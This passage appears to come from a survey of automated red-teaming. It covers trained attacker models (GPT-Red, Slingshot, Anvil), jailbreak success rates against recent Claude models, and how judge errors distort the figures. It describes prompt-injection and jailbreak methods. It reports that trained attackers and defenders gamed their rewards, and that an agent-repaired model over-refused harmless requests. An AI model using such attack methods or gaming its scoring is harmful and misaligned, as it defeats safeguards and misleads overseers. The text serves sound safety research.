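The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), runs several attempts at the same goal and compares them. An attempt with reward r gets the advantage

(r − μ) / σ,

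where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in that group. Training then makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If four attempts score 0, 0, 0 and 0.8, each failure has an advantage of about −0.58 and the success has 1.73. If all four score 0, nothing separates them and the attacker learns nothing.

Most attacks fail early in training, so Bullwinkel and colleagues add a second reward for prompts that stick to the goal, follow the assigned strategy and make sense. They also train the attacker alone at first, on single prompts and then on conversations, so that the defender does not dominate from the start. After that, the two models are trained in turns, with one frozen while the other learns.

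The attacker and the defender can each learn to exploit the scoring. In multi-turn training, the attacker often began to answer the harmful request itself instead of getting the target to do so, so the program gives such prompts no reward. The defender also gets no reward for answering an English request largely in a non-Latin script, because the judge might score such an answer wrongly.

The trained attackers also worked against models they had not been trained against, and the trained defenders became competitive with those from earlier self-play methods while keeping their general abilities. Models without safety training were not automatically good attackers. This qualifies the finding of Panfilov and colleagues that a model's success as an attacker rises with its general ability once it no longer refuses, since practice at attacking evidently helps as well.

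The main weakness was that the attacks became more and more alike, as they had with Perez and colleagues' red model. A defender that faces only one style of attack may stay vulnerable to others. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two recent remedies for this lack of variety, but neither solved the problem. OpenAI trains its attacker against a varied group of defenders at once. It expects the defenders' growing resistance to force the attacker into more diverse attacks, but it reports no measure of that diversity.

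### GPT-Red and the training of GPT-5.6

In July 2026, OpenAI announced GPT-Red, a model that attacks other models. OpenAI trained it in simulated situations, each with rules for what it could control, such as part of a file or the body of an email, and what counted as a successful attack. The training used as much computation as some of OpenAI's largest post-training runs, which follow a model's initial learning from text. By the end, GPT-Red could break nearly every model it faced, up to and including GPT-5.5.

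To compare GPT-Red with human red teamers, OpenAI rebuilt a published test of indirect prompt injection, in which the malicious instruction sits in material that the model fetches. The humans and GPT-Red separately devised attacks on GPT-5.1, in scenarios that were not used to train GPT-Red. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the humans in 13%. OpenAI does not say how many attempts or how much time each side had. More attempts raise the chance of succeeding in a scenario, so some of the gap may be due to GPT-Red making more attempts rather than better ones.

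Another test is more informative about the value of training. OpenAI compared GPT-Red with GPT-5.5, which had only written instructions to guide it, as attackers against a coding agent in ten scenarios where the agent might leak sensitive data. GPT-Red succeeded in more scenarios and used fewer tokens, though ten is a small sample.

GPT-Red also attacked a working AI-run vending machine that Andon Labs had built for OpenAI's office. It first refined its attacks on a close simulation, then used them on the real machine and achieved all three of its goals. It cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, made the machine order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancelled another customer's order. OpenAI disclosed the vulnerabilities, and new safeguards are in testing.

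OpenAI had used earlier versions of GPT-Red in training each production model since GPT-5.3, and it used the finished version to generate prompt injections for training GPT-5.6. The resulting model, GPT-5.6 Sol, fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, a term that usually means injections in the prompt itself. On OpenAI's hardest benchmark of direct injections, it fails one sixth as often as OpenAI's best model from four months earlier.

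The 84% and 0.05% figures measure different things, so they can't be read as a before-and-after comparison. The first is the share of scenarios in which indirect injections succeeded against GPT-5.1. The second is the average success rate per attempt for direct injections against GPT-5.6 Sol, or one success in 2,000 attempts. If attempts were independent and equally likely to work, 1,000 of them would produce at least one success about 39% of the time. The true figure is probably lower because real scenarios differ in difficulty, but an attacker who keeps trying still has a better than 0.05% chance of succeeding at least once.

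GPT-5.6 Sol had also trained on GPT-Red's own attacks, and a different attacker might find new ones. The average can also hide variation between kinds of attack. An early version of GPT-Red found a new class of direct injection that worked at least 95% of the time on GPT-5.1. OpenAI says this class works less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, which could still be far above 0.05%.

A model can become harder to attack by doing less. OpenAI checked for this with general capability tests and tasks designed to detect over-refusal (refusing harmless requests). It found no loss of normal capabilities and concluded that the model had become better at resisting malicious instructions, but it gives no over-refusal rates.

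### From prompt injection to jailbreaks

All of these GPT-Red results concern prompt injection, so they are weak evidence about jailbreaks. A model should ignore an injected instruction even if it asks for something harmless, such as a lower price. In a jailbreak, the request comes from the user, and the model has to decide whether its rules allow the content. A model can learn to ignore instructions from the wrong source without getting better at recognising a disguised harmful request.

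The method transfers more easily than the numbers do. AdvGRPO uses nearly the same pair of rewards for jailbreaks, and OpenAI's attacker could in principle be rewarded for any failure that a program can check.

An experiment at Radboud University falls between the two problems. In *David vs. Goliath*, Nellessen and Kachman (2026) trained a small attacker, Slingshot, to talk to a larger model, the Operator, which controls simulated banking, travel and office software. Slingshot has no tools of its own and must get the Operator to take an action it would normally refuse. The files and emails contain no hidden instructions, and Slingshot's messages are identifiable as an outsider's, so the attack must overcome a refusal, as a jailbreak does.

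Success does not depend on anyone's reading of a reply. The software checks whether the Operator made the prohibited tool calls, with the right details, or gave away a particular secret. This avoids much of the doubt about judges. Slingshot's reward is

R = (R_success + R_shape) × P_quit × P_refusal × P_gibberish,

where R_success is 1 if the check confirms the attack and 0 otherwise. R_shape, between 0 and 1, is a judge model's score for how coherent the attack was. The remaining terms are penalties: a refusal anywhere in the conversation halves the reward, and the Operator's ending the conversation multiplies it by 0.4. A successful attack with a coherence score of 0.6 and one refusal along the way earns 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8. A failed attack with the same score that also made the Operator quit earns 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.12.

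The coherence score gives the attacker something to learn from before its first successes. When Nellessen and Kachman removed it, the final success rate fell from 67.0% to 58.5%. They also split the training equally between an ordinary Operator and one told to be vigilant about security, since an attacker may seldom succeed if it trains only on hard targets and may learn tricks that fail elsewhere if it trains only on easy ones.

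Slingshot's success rate on the hardest held-out tasks was 67.0%, against a baseline of 1.7%, with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model as the Operator. The expected number of attempts before the first success fell from 52.3 to 1.3, but these two figures, like PAIR's query averages, cover only the tasks that the attacker solved. Without further training, Slingshot succeeded 56.0% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 39.2% against Meta-SecAlign-8B, an open model with extra defensive training. All 575 tasks are variations on a set of hand-written scenarios, so the held-out tasks may closely resemble those used in training.

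Slingshot could have used many turns, but it mostly settled on short, instruction-like messages with little extended persuasion. The reward may have encouraged this, because each further turn risks a refusal, which halves the reward. Still, the result is evidence against the assumption that longer conversations always make stronger attacks.

### Anvil and the human testers

Anthropic instead built its attacker from Claude, relying on the model's general reasoning and its skill as an agent. According to *Previous goals*, Anthropic's archive of its safety targets, the company set a goal in February 2026 to have an automated method by January 2027 that found jailbreaks at least as well as the hundreds of people in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to look for them.

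In October Anthropic announced that it had met the goal. It had compared the system with bounties held between April and September on its biological weapons classifiers, the separate models that screen for dangerous content. The comparison covered eight questions, each tested against three generations of classifier. The automated system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 pairings and tied in the other. It needed 24 to 48 hours, whereas the bounties had run for weeks to months.

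That announcement did not name the system. 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a Chinese press report, summarises the technical post in which Anthropic called it Anvil, and gives the same result for the 24 pairs. Anvil starts many independent Claude sessions that attack the target and its classifiers in parallel. Researchers can suggest opening strategies, and each session then adapts to the replies it gets. The sessions resemble PAIR's parallel streams, but each can plan its own long attack and use tools.

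The biosecurity test was hard for human attackers. In one bounty, people spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a high-severity jailbreak for one of the eight questions and weaker ones for three more. Anvil's 24 results are not independent, because the same eight questions recur, but 23 wins and a tie are hard to explain by luck. Its jailbreaks were also more severe on average for the same number of requests, so its lead did not come only from making more requests.

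Better access may explain some of Anvil's success. 智东西 notes that Anthropic's previous automated system lacked tools for probing the classifiers' scores, which implies that Anvil has them. On a similar budget, Anvil completed 118 of 124 cybersecurity tasks, while the older system completed 75. If the bounty participants saw only replies and refusals, Anvil had information that an outside attacker would not have.

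People still found a wider range of strategies than Anvil did. Claude sorted samples of the human and automated attacks into 54 strategies, of which 30 were found by both, 18 only by people and six only by Anvil. Anvil scored higher on average with 21 of the 30 shared strategies. The six that only Anvil found had a median score of 0.65, compared with 0.38 for the 18 that only people found. A company that dropped its human testers would therefore lose a third of the known strategies, though mostly weaker ones.

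In cybersecurity, a strict counting rule widened the gap between Anvil and outside experts. The test combined six tasks with four model endpoints, and Anvil got past the safeguards in all 24 combinations, taking 0.5 to 3.5 hours each. The experts tried 22 and reported success in 11, but in nine of those they had used a less protected model to write or run part of the attack code. Those nine did not count, because Anthropic's definition required the protected model to do everything itself. That definition suits a test of one model's safeguards, but real attackers can combine models, so the looser count is a better guide to what skilled people could achieve.

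The most dramatic comparison between Anvil and human experts comes from a test of whether an attacker could make a model reveal its private reasoning, not from a biosecurity test. Anvil found its first substantial leak after 435 requests, while human experts needed about 102,200, some 235 times as many.

The ratio compares two single events, and luck can strongly affect when a first success comes. More reliable evidence of Anvil's lead is that it had succeeded on at least 38 of 76 target tasks by 102,200 requests. The worst leaks on each side were about equally severe. The experts took a little over 27 hours to reach their first leak, or roughly one request a second, so they were probably running their own scripts, which would make this a comparison between two kinds of automation, one directed by people.

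### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic used Anvil to compare successive versions of the classifiers that guard against reasoning leaks. It built a library of 79 sessions, each pairing a task with a strategy that had worked before. Evaluations using this library took three hours instead of about a day and ranked the versions in the same order as the longer evaluations. The table gives 智东西's figures for earlier and later versions.

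| Measure | Model | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests before half of Anvil's sessions obtained a substantial leak | Opus 5.5 | 2,631 | 9,003 |
| Requests before half of Anvil's sessions obtained a substantial leak | Fable 5.1 | 1,254 | 3,764 |
| Fixed attacks that the classifier missed on replay | not specified | 31.5% | 0.4% |
| Success rate of reasoning extraction in real traffic | Opus 5 | 18.6% | 8.1% |
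| Success rate of reasoning extraction in real traffic | Fable 5.1 | 33.8% | 0% |

The size of the improvement depends heavily on the test. On replayed attacks, the miss rate fell nearly eightyfold, but when Anvil could adapt to the new classifier, it needed only about three times as many requests as before. A developer that looked only at the replayed attacks would badly overestimate its progress. Anthropic made other improvements over the same period and does not credit Anvil with the whole fall seen in real traffic.

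These figures cover reasoning leaks and do not show whether the biosecurity classifiers improved. In cybersecurity, the existing safeguards raised the number of messages Anvil needed by up to 28 times, but Anvil still completed most of the tasks. The extra messages matter to an attacker who pays for each one or whose account the company may close.

An agent can also work directly on the defence. In *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*, Skye and Eam (2026) describe a small experiment inspired by Anvil. They gave GPT-6.1 Sol 12 hours to restore the safeguards that had been removed from a version of Gemma 4 12B. The agent wrote its own training examples, tested each retrained model and used the results to design the next one.

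On questions held back for the final test, the judge found harmful assistance in 470 of 663 verdicts before the repair and in one afterwards, compared with 26 for the official Gemma release. Refusals of harmless requests rose from none to 25 of 348, about 7%, compared with eight for the official release. This increase exceeded Skye and Eam's limit of five percentage points, although the agent had stayed within it on its practice questions. The test questions were fixed, so the experiment does not test the repaired model against an attacker that responds to its refusals.

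### Why OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal

OpenAI keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it releases so that other people can't use the malicious skills it trained into the attacker. The public gets only the defensive benefit, through models such as GPT-5.6 Sol. The case for withholding an attacker is strong when it can break nearly every model, because anyone with a copy could immediately use it against systems whose owners had not yet fixed them. However, withholding GPT-Red also prevents other developers from testing their own models with it.

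Anvil raises a similar issue, since its strength comes largely from Claude, which Anthropic sells. Stronger Claude models generally make Anvil more successful. But when Anthropic left the attacking model's own safeguards on, those safeguards blocked up to 97% of the red-teaming sessions, 85% of those at the first request. A customer with ordinary access would therefore struggle to reproduce the system.

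Nellessen and Kachman, by contrast, contacted the companies whose models they had tested, then released Slingshot's weights, their code and the tasks so that others could repeat the work. Training Slingshot took 156 hours of computing on A100 processors and used no human examples of successful attacks. Many groups could train their own attacker with those resources, so OpenAI is withholding a particularly strong attacker but not preventing others from using the technique. Anthropic says it cannot assure any specific level of protection against future attackers, because they keep adapting.

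## How often do these attacks succeed now, and can the figures be trusted?

Anvil and GPT-Red run inside the companies that built them. Outsiders have to use published methods and open models, and Franco's *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* tests how well those work. The AI security lab that Franco heads at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence ran PAIR, TAP and two simpler attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

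### PAIR and TAP against recent Claude models

The 7,826 harmful requests fall into ten categories. Open Qwen models without safety training wrote the attacks and had no access to the targets beyond their replies. PAIR ran eight streams of up to twelve rounds, so it could send up to 96 prompts per request. TAP could send up to 24. Persuasive Adversarial Prompts (PAP) rewords each request once to make it persuasive, without using the target's reply. The last attack puts each request into six disguises that don't change in response to the target.

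During each attack, a scoring model flagged apparent successes. Five judge models, each from a different company, then reviewed the flagged replies. A reply counted as a jailbreak only if at least four of the five classified it as one.

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 7.66% (333 of 4,346) | 4.70% (177 of 3,766) | not run |
| TAP | 8.52% (667 of 7,826) | 5.02% (393 of 7,826) | 8.75% (685 of 7,826) |
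| Persuasive rewrite | 3.00% (235 of 7,826) | 0.42% (33 of 7,826) | 7.63% (597 of 7,826) |
| Fixed disguises | 0.17% (80 of 46,956) | 0.04% (17 of 46,956) | not run |

These rates are far below PAIR's 48% on GPT-4 in 2024, but the requests and the judging rule have changed too much to measure the drop exactly. The fixed disguises hardly worked, and Franco credits safety training with fixing those well-documented vulnerabilities.

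The samples are large enough that the standard error of each TAP rate is only about 0.3 percentage points, so TAP succeeded equally often on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 and clearly less often on Fable 5. Fable 5.1, the newest of the three models, was the easiest to jailbreak across TAP and the persuasive rewrite combined.

Franco concludes that even the best-tested models remain "reliably breakable" under sustained automated pressure. That is too strong for any single request, since TAP failed on more than 91% of requests on every model. The conclusion fits better when an attacker has a long list of requests and would be content with any success.

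### A changed attacker, missing runs and empty replies

The comparison between the Fable models has a serious weakness. Franco attacked Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 with one Qwen model, and attacked Fable 5.1 some months later with a newer one, because the first was no longer the strongest available. A better attacker could make Fable 5.1 look weaker than it is.

Franco gives reasons to think that the new attacker doesn't explain all of the difference between the Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 results. A stronger attacker should help all the attacks about equally, but the persuasive rewrite succeeded 18 times as often on Fable 5.1, while TAP's success rate did not double. On one category of request, TAP's rate fell by nearly half, which a stronger attacker alone would not cause.

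The argument from uneven gains is not very convincing. The persuasive rewrite depends heavily on the quality of the writing because it gets one try per request, whereas TAP can make up for poor writing with two dozen tries. In Sabbaghi and colleagues' tests, changing the attacker model alone more than tripled PAIR's success rate on one target. Franco stands by the direction of the difference between the Fable models but not its size. Nobody has attacked Fable 5 again with the newer Qwen model, which would settle the matter.

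Several runs are missing or incomplete. A software fault stopped PAIR on Fable 5 after 27 of the 55 subcategories, and PAIR covered only 38 on Opus 4.8. The lab gave up on running PAIR against Fable 5.1 because of the cost. Running the remaining requests on Fable 5 could only add to PAIR's 177 successes, but it could raise or lower the 4.70% success rate, which Franco calls a lower bound.

PAIR may have been more successful than TAP against Fable 5, although the partial run also makes it look weaker. In the five categories PAIR reached, it succeeded 177 times and TAP 151 times, even though only TAP covered all the requests in them. But PAIR was allowed four times as many prompts, so these counts don't show that it is the better method.

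The models also differed in how often they replied. Opus 4.8 returned text in 91.0% of the TAP and persuasive-rewrite attempts, Fable 5.1 in 76.4% and Fable 5 in 56.1%. An empty reply cannot count as a jailbreak, so Franco recalculated the rates using only the attempts that drew a reply.

| Attack | Attempts counted | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | all | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
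| TAP | answered only | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| Persuasive rewrite | all | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Persuasive rewrite | answered only | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

Fable 5 loses most of its advantage against TAP but keeps the one against the persuasive rewrite. Franco takes this as a sign that the three models differ in how well they resist persuasion but hardly in how well they resist a search.

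The rates over all attempts are the better guide to risk, because an empty reply gives nothing to someone seeking forbidden content. The recalculated rates are meant to describe the model's judgement when it replies, but they do so imperfectly because each model answered a different set of prompts. If Fable 5 stayed silent on the worst requests, the ones it answered were milder than those Opus 4.8 answered.

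Some of the silence may come from added safeguards rather than from the model itself. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, and Fable adds safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Franco's counts do not separate the two causes. The test also contained only harmful requests, so it cannot show whether Fable 5 is silent as often on harmless ones.

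### What OpenAI and outside testers report

Developers publish their own figures, which usually measure something other than attack success. In OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

That 8.5% matches TAP's 8.52% on Opus 4.8 only by coincidence, because the two figures measure different things. OpenAI's covers one subject and counts refusals, so a useless answer lowers the refusal rate as much as a dangerous one. Franco's covers ten categories and counts an attack as successful only if four judges find the reply harmful. OpenAI also runs safety classifiers around the model and checks for misuse afterwards, and the refusal rate doesn't include the effect of either.

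OpenAI says jailbreaks work much less well on GPT-6 Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol, even when the attack extends over a long conversation. It bases this on offline tests and a programme of internal and external attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) treats static and multi-turn jailbreak tests separately, which is useful because a model can learn to resist a fixed set of prompts and still be jailbroken in a conversation.

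In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) highlights OpenAI's admission in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) that both models in the next release had become easier to jailbreak. OpenAI responded by changing where the models refuse high-risk requests, and Mowshowitz considers the problem partly mitigated. Together with Franco's result on Fable 5.1, this suggests that resistance can fall from one version to the next at more than one company. The doubt about a changed attacker applies to the OpenAI evidence too, unless OpenAI kept its tests the same.

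A result can also depend on which safeguards are switched on. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers several variants of the model with the same weights. An early variant, with the separate biological classifiers switched off, rarely refused a benchmark's requests for help in evading biological screening. After SecureBio reported this to OpenAI, the company supplied an updated variant that refused every request. The variants with full production safeguards had refused throughout.

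SecureBio's benchmark measured refusals and did not include an attacker that rewrote its requests, so little can be inferred from it about how GPT-6.2 Astra would fare against PAIR. But it shows that "the success rate on GPT-6.2 Astra" is an incomplete description. With the classifiers off, a tester in late October would have found that the model almost always complied on this benchmark, and a customer in November would have found that it always refused.

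### How often judges are wrong

All attack success rates depend on a judge, and judges can count failed attacks as jailbreaks (false positives) or miss actual jailbreaks (false negatives).

For the 2024 version of PAIR, Chao and colleagues compared six candidate judges on 100 pairs of prompts and replies. Three experts labelled every pair, with 95% agreement, and the comparison treated the majority label as correct.

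| Judge | Agreement with the experts | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88% | 16% | 7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 74% | 7% | 51% |
| Rule-based classifier from the GCG paper | 80% | 23% | 16% |
| Small BERT classifier | 66% | 4% | 74% |
| Classifier from a 2023 competition | 81% | 11% | 30% |
| Llama Guard | 76% | 7% | 47% |

GPT-4 agreed with the experts most often, but Chao and colleagues chose Llama Guard. They thought it more important to avoid counting harmless replies as jailbreaks than to catch every real one. Llama Guard is also open, so others could reproduce their results. The BERT classifier had even fewer false positives, but it missed nearly three quarters of the jailbreaks.

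The effect of these errors depends on how often the attack really works. If the true success rate is p, the false-positive rate is α and the false-negative rate is β, the judge will report

p(1 − β) + (1 − p)α.

GPT-4 catches 93% of successful attacks and wrongly counts 16% of failed ones as successes. If an attack really succeeds 5% of the time, the measured success rate would be about 20%, with 4.65 percentage points from real successes and 15.2 from failures. Fewer than a quarter of the replies labelled as jailbreaks would be real ones. If the attack really succeeds half the time, the two kinds of error partly cancel, and the measured rate would be 54.5%.

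Llama Guard would score the same 5% success rate as 9.3% and the same 50% rate as 30%. The same judge can therefore overstate an attack's success against well-defended targets and understate it against weak ones. This may help explain why PAIR's score rose on GPT-3.5 but fell on GPT-4 when JailbreakBench used a different judge.

The error rates are uncertain. The published percentages fit a set of 43 jailbreaks and 57 failures, so GPT-4's 16% is probably nine mistakes on the 57 failures. The 95% confidence interval for nine out of 57 is about 9% to 27%, which would put the reported rate in the first example between 13% and 31%.

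These error rates also may not apply to every target. PAIR can send up to 90 prompts for each goal. If Llama Guard misclassified 7% of replies to failed attempts as jailbreaks, independently each time, it would have flagged a jailbreak for almost every goal on every model. But it flagged jailbreaks for only 4% of goals on Llama-2 and 0% on one of the Claude models. Even if every jailbreak flagged on Llama-2 was a mistake, the false-positive rate there was only about 0.05% per reply.

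This is probably because a flat refusal is easy to recognise, while many of the 57 failures in the comparison were borderline replies. The jump from 5% to 20% is therefore realistic for targets that tend to answer evasively or at length, but too large for those that simply decline. A judge's error rate needs to be measured on the replies that a particular attack draws from a particular target.

### False alarms in a loop that stops at the first success

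Small judge errors add up over a long search. Over 90 failed attempts, PAIR's default maximum, a judge with a 1% false-positive rate would wrongly report a success on about 60% of goals (1 − 0.99⁹⁰). To keep that share below 5%, the judge could wrongly accept no more than about one failed reply in 1,750. A test on 100 examples is too small to establish such a low rate.

In Franco's results, the five judges upheld only 15.5% of the successes that the scoring model had flagged when PAIR attacked Opus 4.8. They upheld 333, so the scoring model must have flagged about 2,150 of the 4,346 attempts. Without the judges' review, PAIR's reported success rate would have been 49% instead of 7.66%.

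The scoring model need not have been very inaccurate to produce this result. By the panel's standard, it raised a false alarm on about 42% of the requests, and with 96 prompts for each request, a false-positive rate of roughly 0.6% per reply would be enough to cause that. With TAP, which could send at most 24 prompts, the same scoring model raised false alarms on about 7% of the requests to Opus 4.8, and the judges upheld 54.4% of what it flagged.

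Treating the scoring model's errors as independent is a simplification, however, because the attacker model reads the score after each failure and revises its prompt to raise it. Over many rounds, it may find prompts that produce harmless replies the scoring model rates as harmful, much as it finds harmful prompts that the target treats as harmless.

A false alarm also ended the search early, because Franco's version of PAIR stopped as soon as the scoring model reported a success. On about 1,800 requests to Opus 4.8, it stopped with a reply that the judges later rejected, although its remaining prompts might have produced a real jailbreak. The second review corrected the count but could not resume those searches, so PAIR might have done better than 7.66% with a more accurate scoring model.

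### What five judges add

Requiring several judges to agree would remove most false positives if the judges erred independently. If each of five judges had GPT-4's error rates from the PAIR comparison, the chance that at least four would wrongly accept the same failed reply would be

5 × 0.16⁴ × 0.84 + 0.16⁵ ≈ 0.3%,

compared with 16% for one judge. The panel would miss about 4% of real jailbreaks, which is also better than the single judge's 7%.

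Real judges' errors are correlated, because the same fluent but useless reply can mislead all of them. Judges also differ in strictness. Among Franco's judges, GPT-6 Astra Pro rated 66.5% of 6,840 flagged replies harmful, Qwen3.8 Max 66.0%, Grok 4.6 59.2%, DeepSeek V4 Pro 58.3% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 20.0%. The rule allows one dissenting vote, which was usually Gemini's, so a reply generally needed a harmful rating from all four of the others.

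Franco kept each judge's verdict, so readers can see what other rules would have produced. The table combines the results for TAP and the persuasive rewrite.

| Judges who must agree | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| at least 1 of 5 | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
| at least 2 of 5 | 9.91% | 4.13% | 9.75% |
| at least 3 of 5 | 8.68% | 3.53% | 9.35% |
| at least 4 of 5 | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
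| all 5 | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

Fable 5 is the hardest to break under every rule. Opus 4.8 looks weaker than Fable 5.1 under the two most lenient rules, but stronger under the others. The attack success rate against Opus 4.8 varies more than sevenfold across the rules, even though the attacks and replies are the same.

Changing the panel of judges lowered the study's headline figure. The June version, *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), used the majority vote of three judges and reported a success rate above 11% for the strongest search on Opus 4.8. The revised version reports 8.52%. One of the original three judges had confirmed 99% to 100% of the flagged replies, so a majority needed only one of the other two.

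The panel also reviews only the replies that the scoring model flagged, so it can remove false positives but can't recover jailbreaks that the scoring model missed. The panel upheld from 15.5% of flagged replies, for PAIR on Opus 4.8, to 93.8%, for TAP on Fable 5.1. In the TAP run on Fable 5.1, the attacker model did its own scoring, whereas a different model, Qwen3.7 Max, scored TAP's attempts on the other two targets. A high share upheld may mean that the scoring was accurate, or that it was strict and discarded real jailbreaks before the panel could review them.

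Nobody has checked a large sample of the five judges' verdicts by hand, so we can't tell which row of the table is most accurate.

### Harmless answers counted as harmful

Judges disagree partly about what counts as a jailbreak. Jenny, Dentan and colleagues point out in *Activation Surgery* (2026) that many studies count any reply other than a refusal as a success, even if it is vague, incomplete or useless. They wanted to count only answers that someone could act on, and asked GPT-4.1 to sort replies into refusals, unrelated answers and actionable answers. It recognised the first two groups well but often put vague replies in the third, and they considered the false-positive rate unacceptably high.

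They addressed this by having a model compare random pairs of replies, because GPT-4.1 was poor at ranking a whole set at once but good at choosing the better of two. They turned the results into a ranking with the Elo system used in chess, then read the top three replies for each request themselves. This is more trustworthy than a single automatic verdict, but it takes too much human effort for a study with thousands of requests.

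Judges also make mistakes about replies that mix refusal and compliance. Franco read a random sample of replies that all five judges had labelled harmful. About a fifth began with a refusal or a defensive or educational framing, then supplied what the attacker had asked for. Someone who read only the openings would have thought the judges were wrong.

That matters for the original PAIR results, because Chao and colleagues cut off the targets' replies after 150 tokens, or roughly a hundred words. Llama Guard therefore had no way to detect whether a reply that began by agreeing would have gone on to say anything useful, or whether one that began by refusing would later have complied.

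The choice of requests can inflate an attack's success rate. A list of "harmful" requests may include harmless ones, such as the request for dating-app tips that Chouldechova and colleagues noticed, and answering them then counts as a failure of the model's safety training. A model may also comply with a request without any attack, as GPT-3.5 often did in HarmBench. Researchers can remove much of this confusion by first running every request without an attack and reporting that rate alongside the attack's.

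Franco notes that judges may give credit to fluent replies whose instructions don't work, which would inflate the success figures. Companies, however, have an interest in defining a jailbreak narrowly, which would lower them. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after its launch, and that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak. Without an agreed definition, nobody can settle such a dispute from the replies alone.

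### Prompts, attempts and requests

Even with a perfect judge, a success rate means little unless the reader knows its denominator. Franco divides successes by attempts, but an attempt can be a single prompt, as with a fixed disguise, or a whole search of up to 24 prompts, as with TAP. The same results on Opus 4.8 look quite different with another denominator.

| Attack on Opus 4.8 | Counted per | Success rate |
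|---|---|---|
| TAP | request, with one full search each | 8.52% |
| TAP | prompt | at least 0.36% |
| Fixed disguises | prompt | 0.17% |
| Fixed disguises | request, with six prompts each | 0.18% to 1.02% |
| TAP and persuasive rewrite | attempt | 5.76% |
| TAP and persuasive rewrite | request, if either one succeeds | 8.52% to 11.53% |

On Franco's figures, TAP succeeds 50 times as often as the fixed disguises, but part of that gap arises because TAP can try up to 24 prompts while each disguise gets a single try. Even if every search used all 24, adaptation would still win, with about twice as many successes per prompt. The true ratio is higher, because TAP stops when it succeeds and deletes prompts that go off topic, so few searches would have reached the limit.

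The combined rate for TAP and the persuasive rewrite is an average over attempts, so it is a poor measure of what an attacker with both methods could do. On Fable 5.1 the average is 8.19%, lower than the 8.75% for TAP alone, although having a second method can only help an attacker. The share of requests on which at least one of the two worked must lie between 8.75% and 16.38%, depending on how much their successes overlap. Hagendorff and colleagues instead counted a request as a success if any of 36 conversations produced a top-scoring reply, which gave a rate of 97.14%.

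The mix of requests also affects the overall rate. Franco's subcategories contain between 28 and 599 requests each, so the largest counts more than twenty times as much as the smallest. A list with the same number of requests in each subcategory would give a different overall rate for the same model.

These success rates, such as TAP's 8.75%, also do not measure how often a model gives harmful answers to people who are not attacking it. Franco warns that with millions of interactions a day, success rates of this size amount to a steady stream of harmful output. Supporting that claim would require knowing the share of those interactions in which someone runs an automated attack, which the study did not set out to measure.

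### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues called their paper *Comparison requires valid measurement*, and the judge formula shows what this involves. Suppose two models have true success rates p₁ and p₂, and the judge makes errors at the same rates on both. The difference between the reported rates is then

(1 − α − β)(p₁ − p₂).

The judge's errors shrink the measured gap between two success rates but don't change which is higher. A true difference of 20 percentage points would appear as about 15 with GPT-4's error rates and about nine with Llama Guard's.

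A judge's ranking of models by attack success is reliable only if its error rates are the same for each model. Suppose an attack truly succeeds 10% of the time on a model that flatly refuses the rest, and 5% of the time on a model that gives long, evasive answers to the rest. A judge that catches 93% of jailbreaks might also wrongly count 0.5% of the flat refusals and 16% of the evasive answers as jailbreaks. The measured success rates would then be about 10% and 20%, so the safer model would look twice as vulnerable.

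A fair comparison between models requires using the same judges for each, but that does not guarantee fairness. Franco argues that any bias in the five judges shifts the rates of all three Claude models in the same direction and so leaves the gaps between them intact. But requiring agreement from all five judges instead of four divides the rate for Opus 4.8 by 4.2 and the rate for Fable 5.1 by only 2.0, so the judges evidently responded differently to the two models' replies.

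These problems least affect large gaps measured within one study, with the same requests, attacker and number of prompts. Fable 5 beat Opus 4.8 under all five judging rules, against the same attacker and on the same requests, and its lead on the persuasive rewrite remained when Franco left out the empty replies. Comparisons across studies are much weaker, and a difference of a few points may come entirely from the judge. To compare a new result with an old one, a researcher would have to score a sample of the old replies with the new judge, which is possible only if the earlier researchers kept them.

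## Which defences hold against an attacker that adapts?

The first defences against automated jailbreaks targeted GCG's gibberish suffixes. A filter for strange text blocks few of PAIR's prompts because they are readable. Chao and colleagues tested both attacks against two of these early defences, a perplexity filter and SmoothLLM.

### Filters for odd strings

Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a language model. For a prompt of n tokens, it is

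exp(−(1/n) × [log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(x_n | x₁, …, x_{n−1})]).

A prompt's perplexity is 20 if the model gives every token a probability of 1/20, and 5,000 if it gives every token a probability of 1/5,000, as it might with a string of unrelated fragments. The filter rejects any prompt whose perplexity exceeds a threshold, which Chao and colleagues set at the highest perplexity among the 100 plain requests in JailbreakBench.

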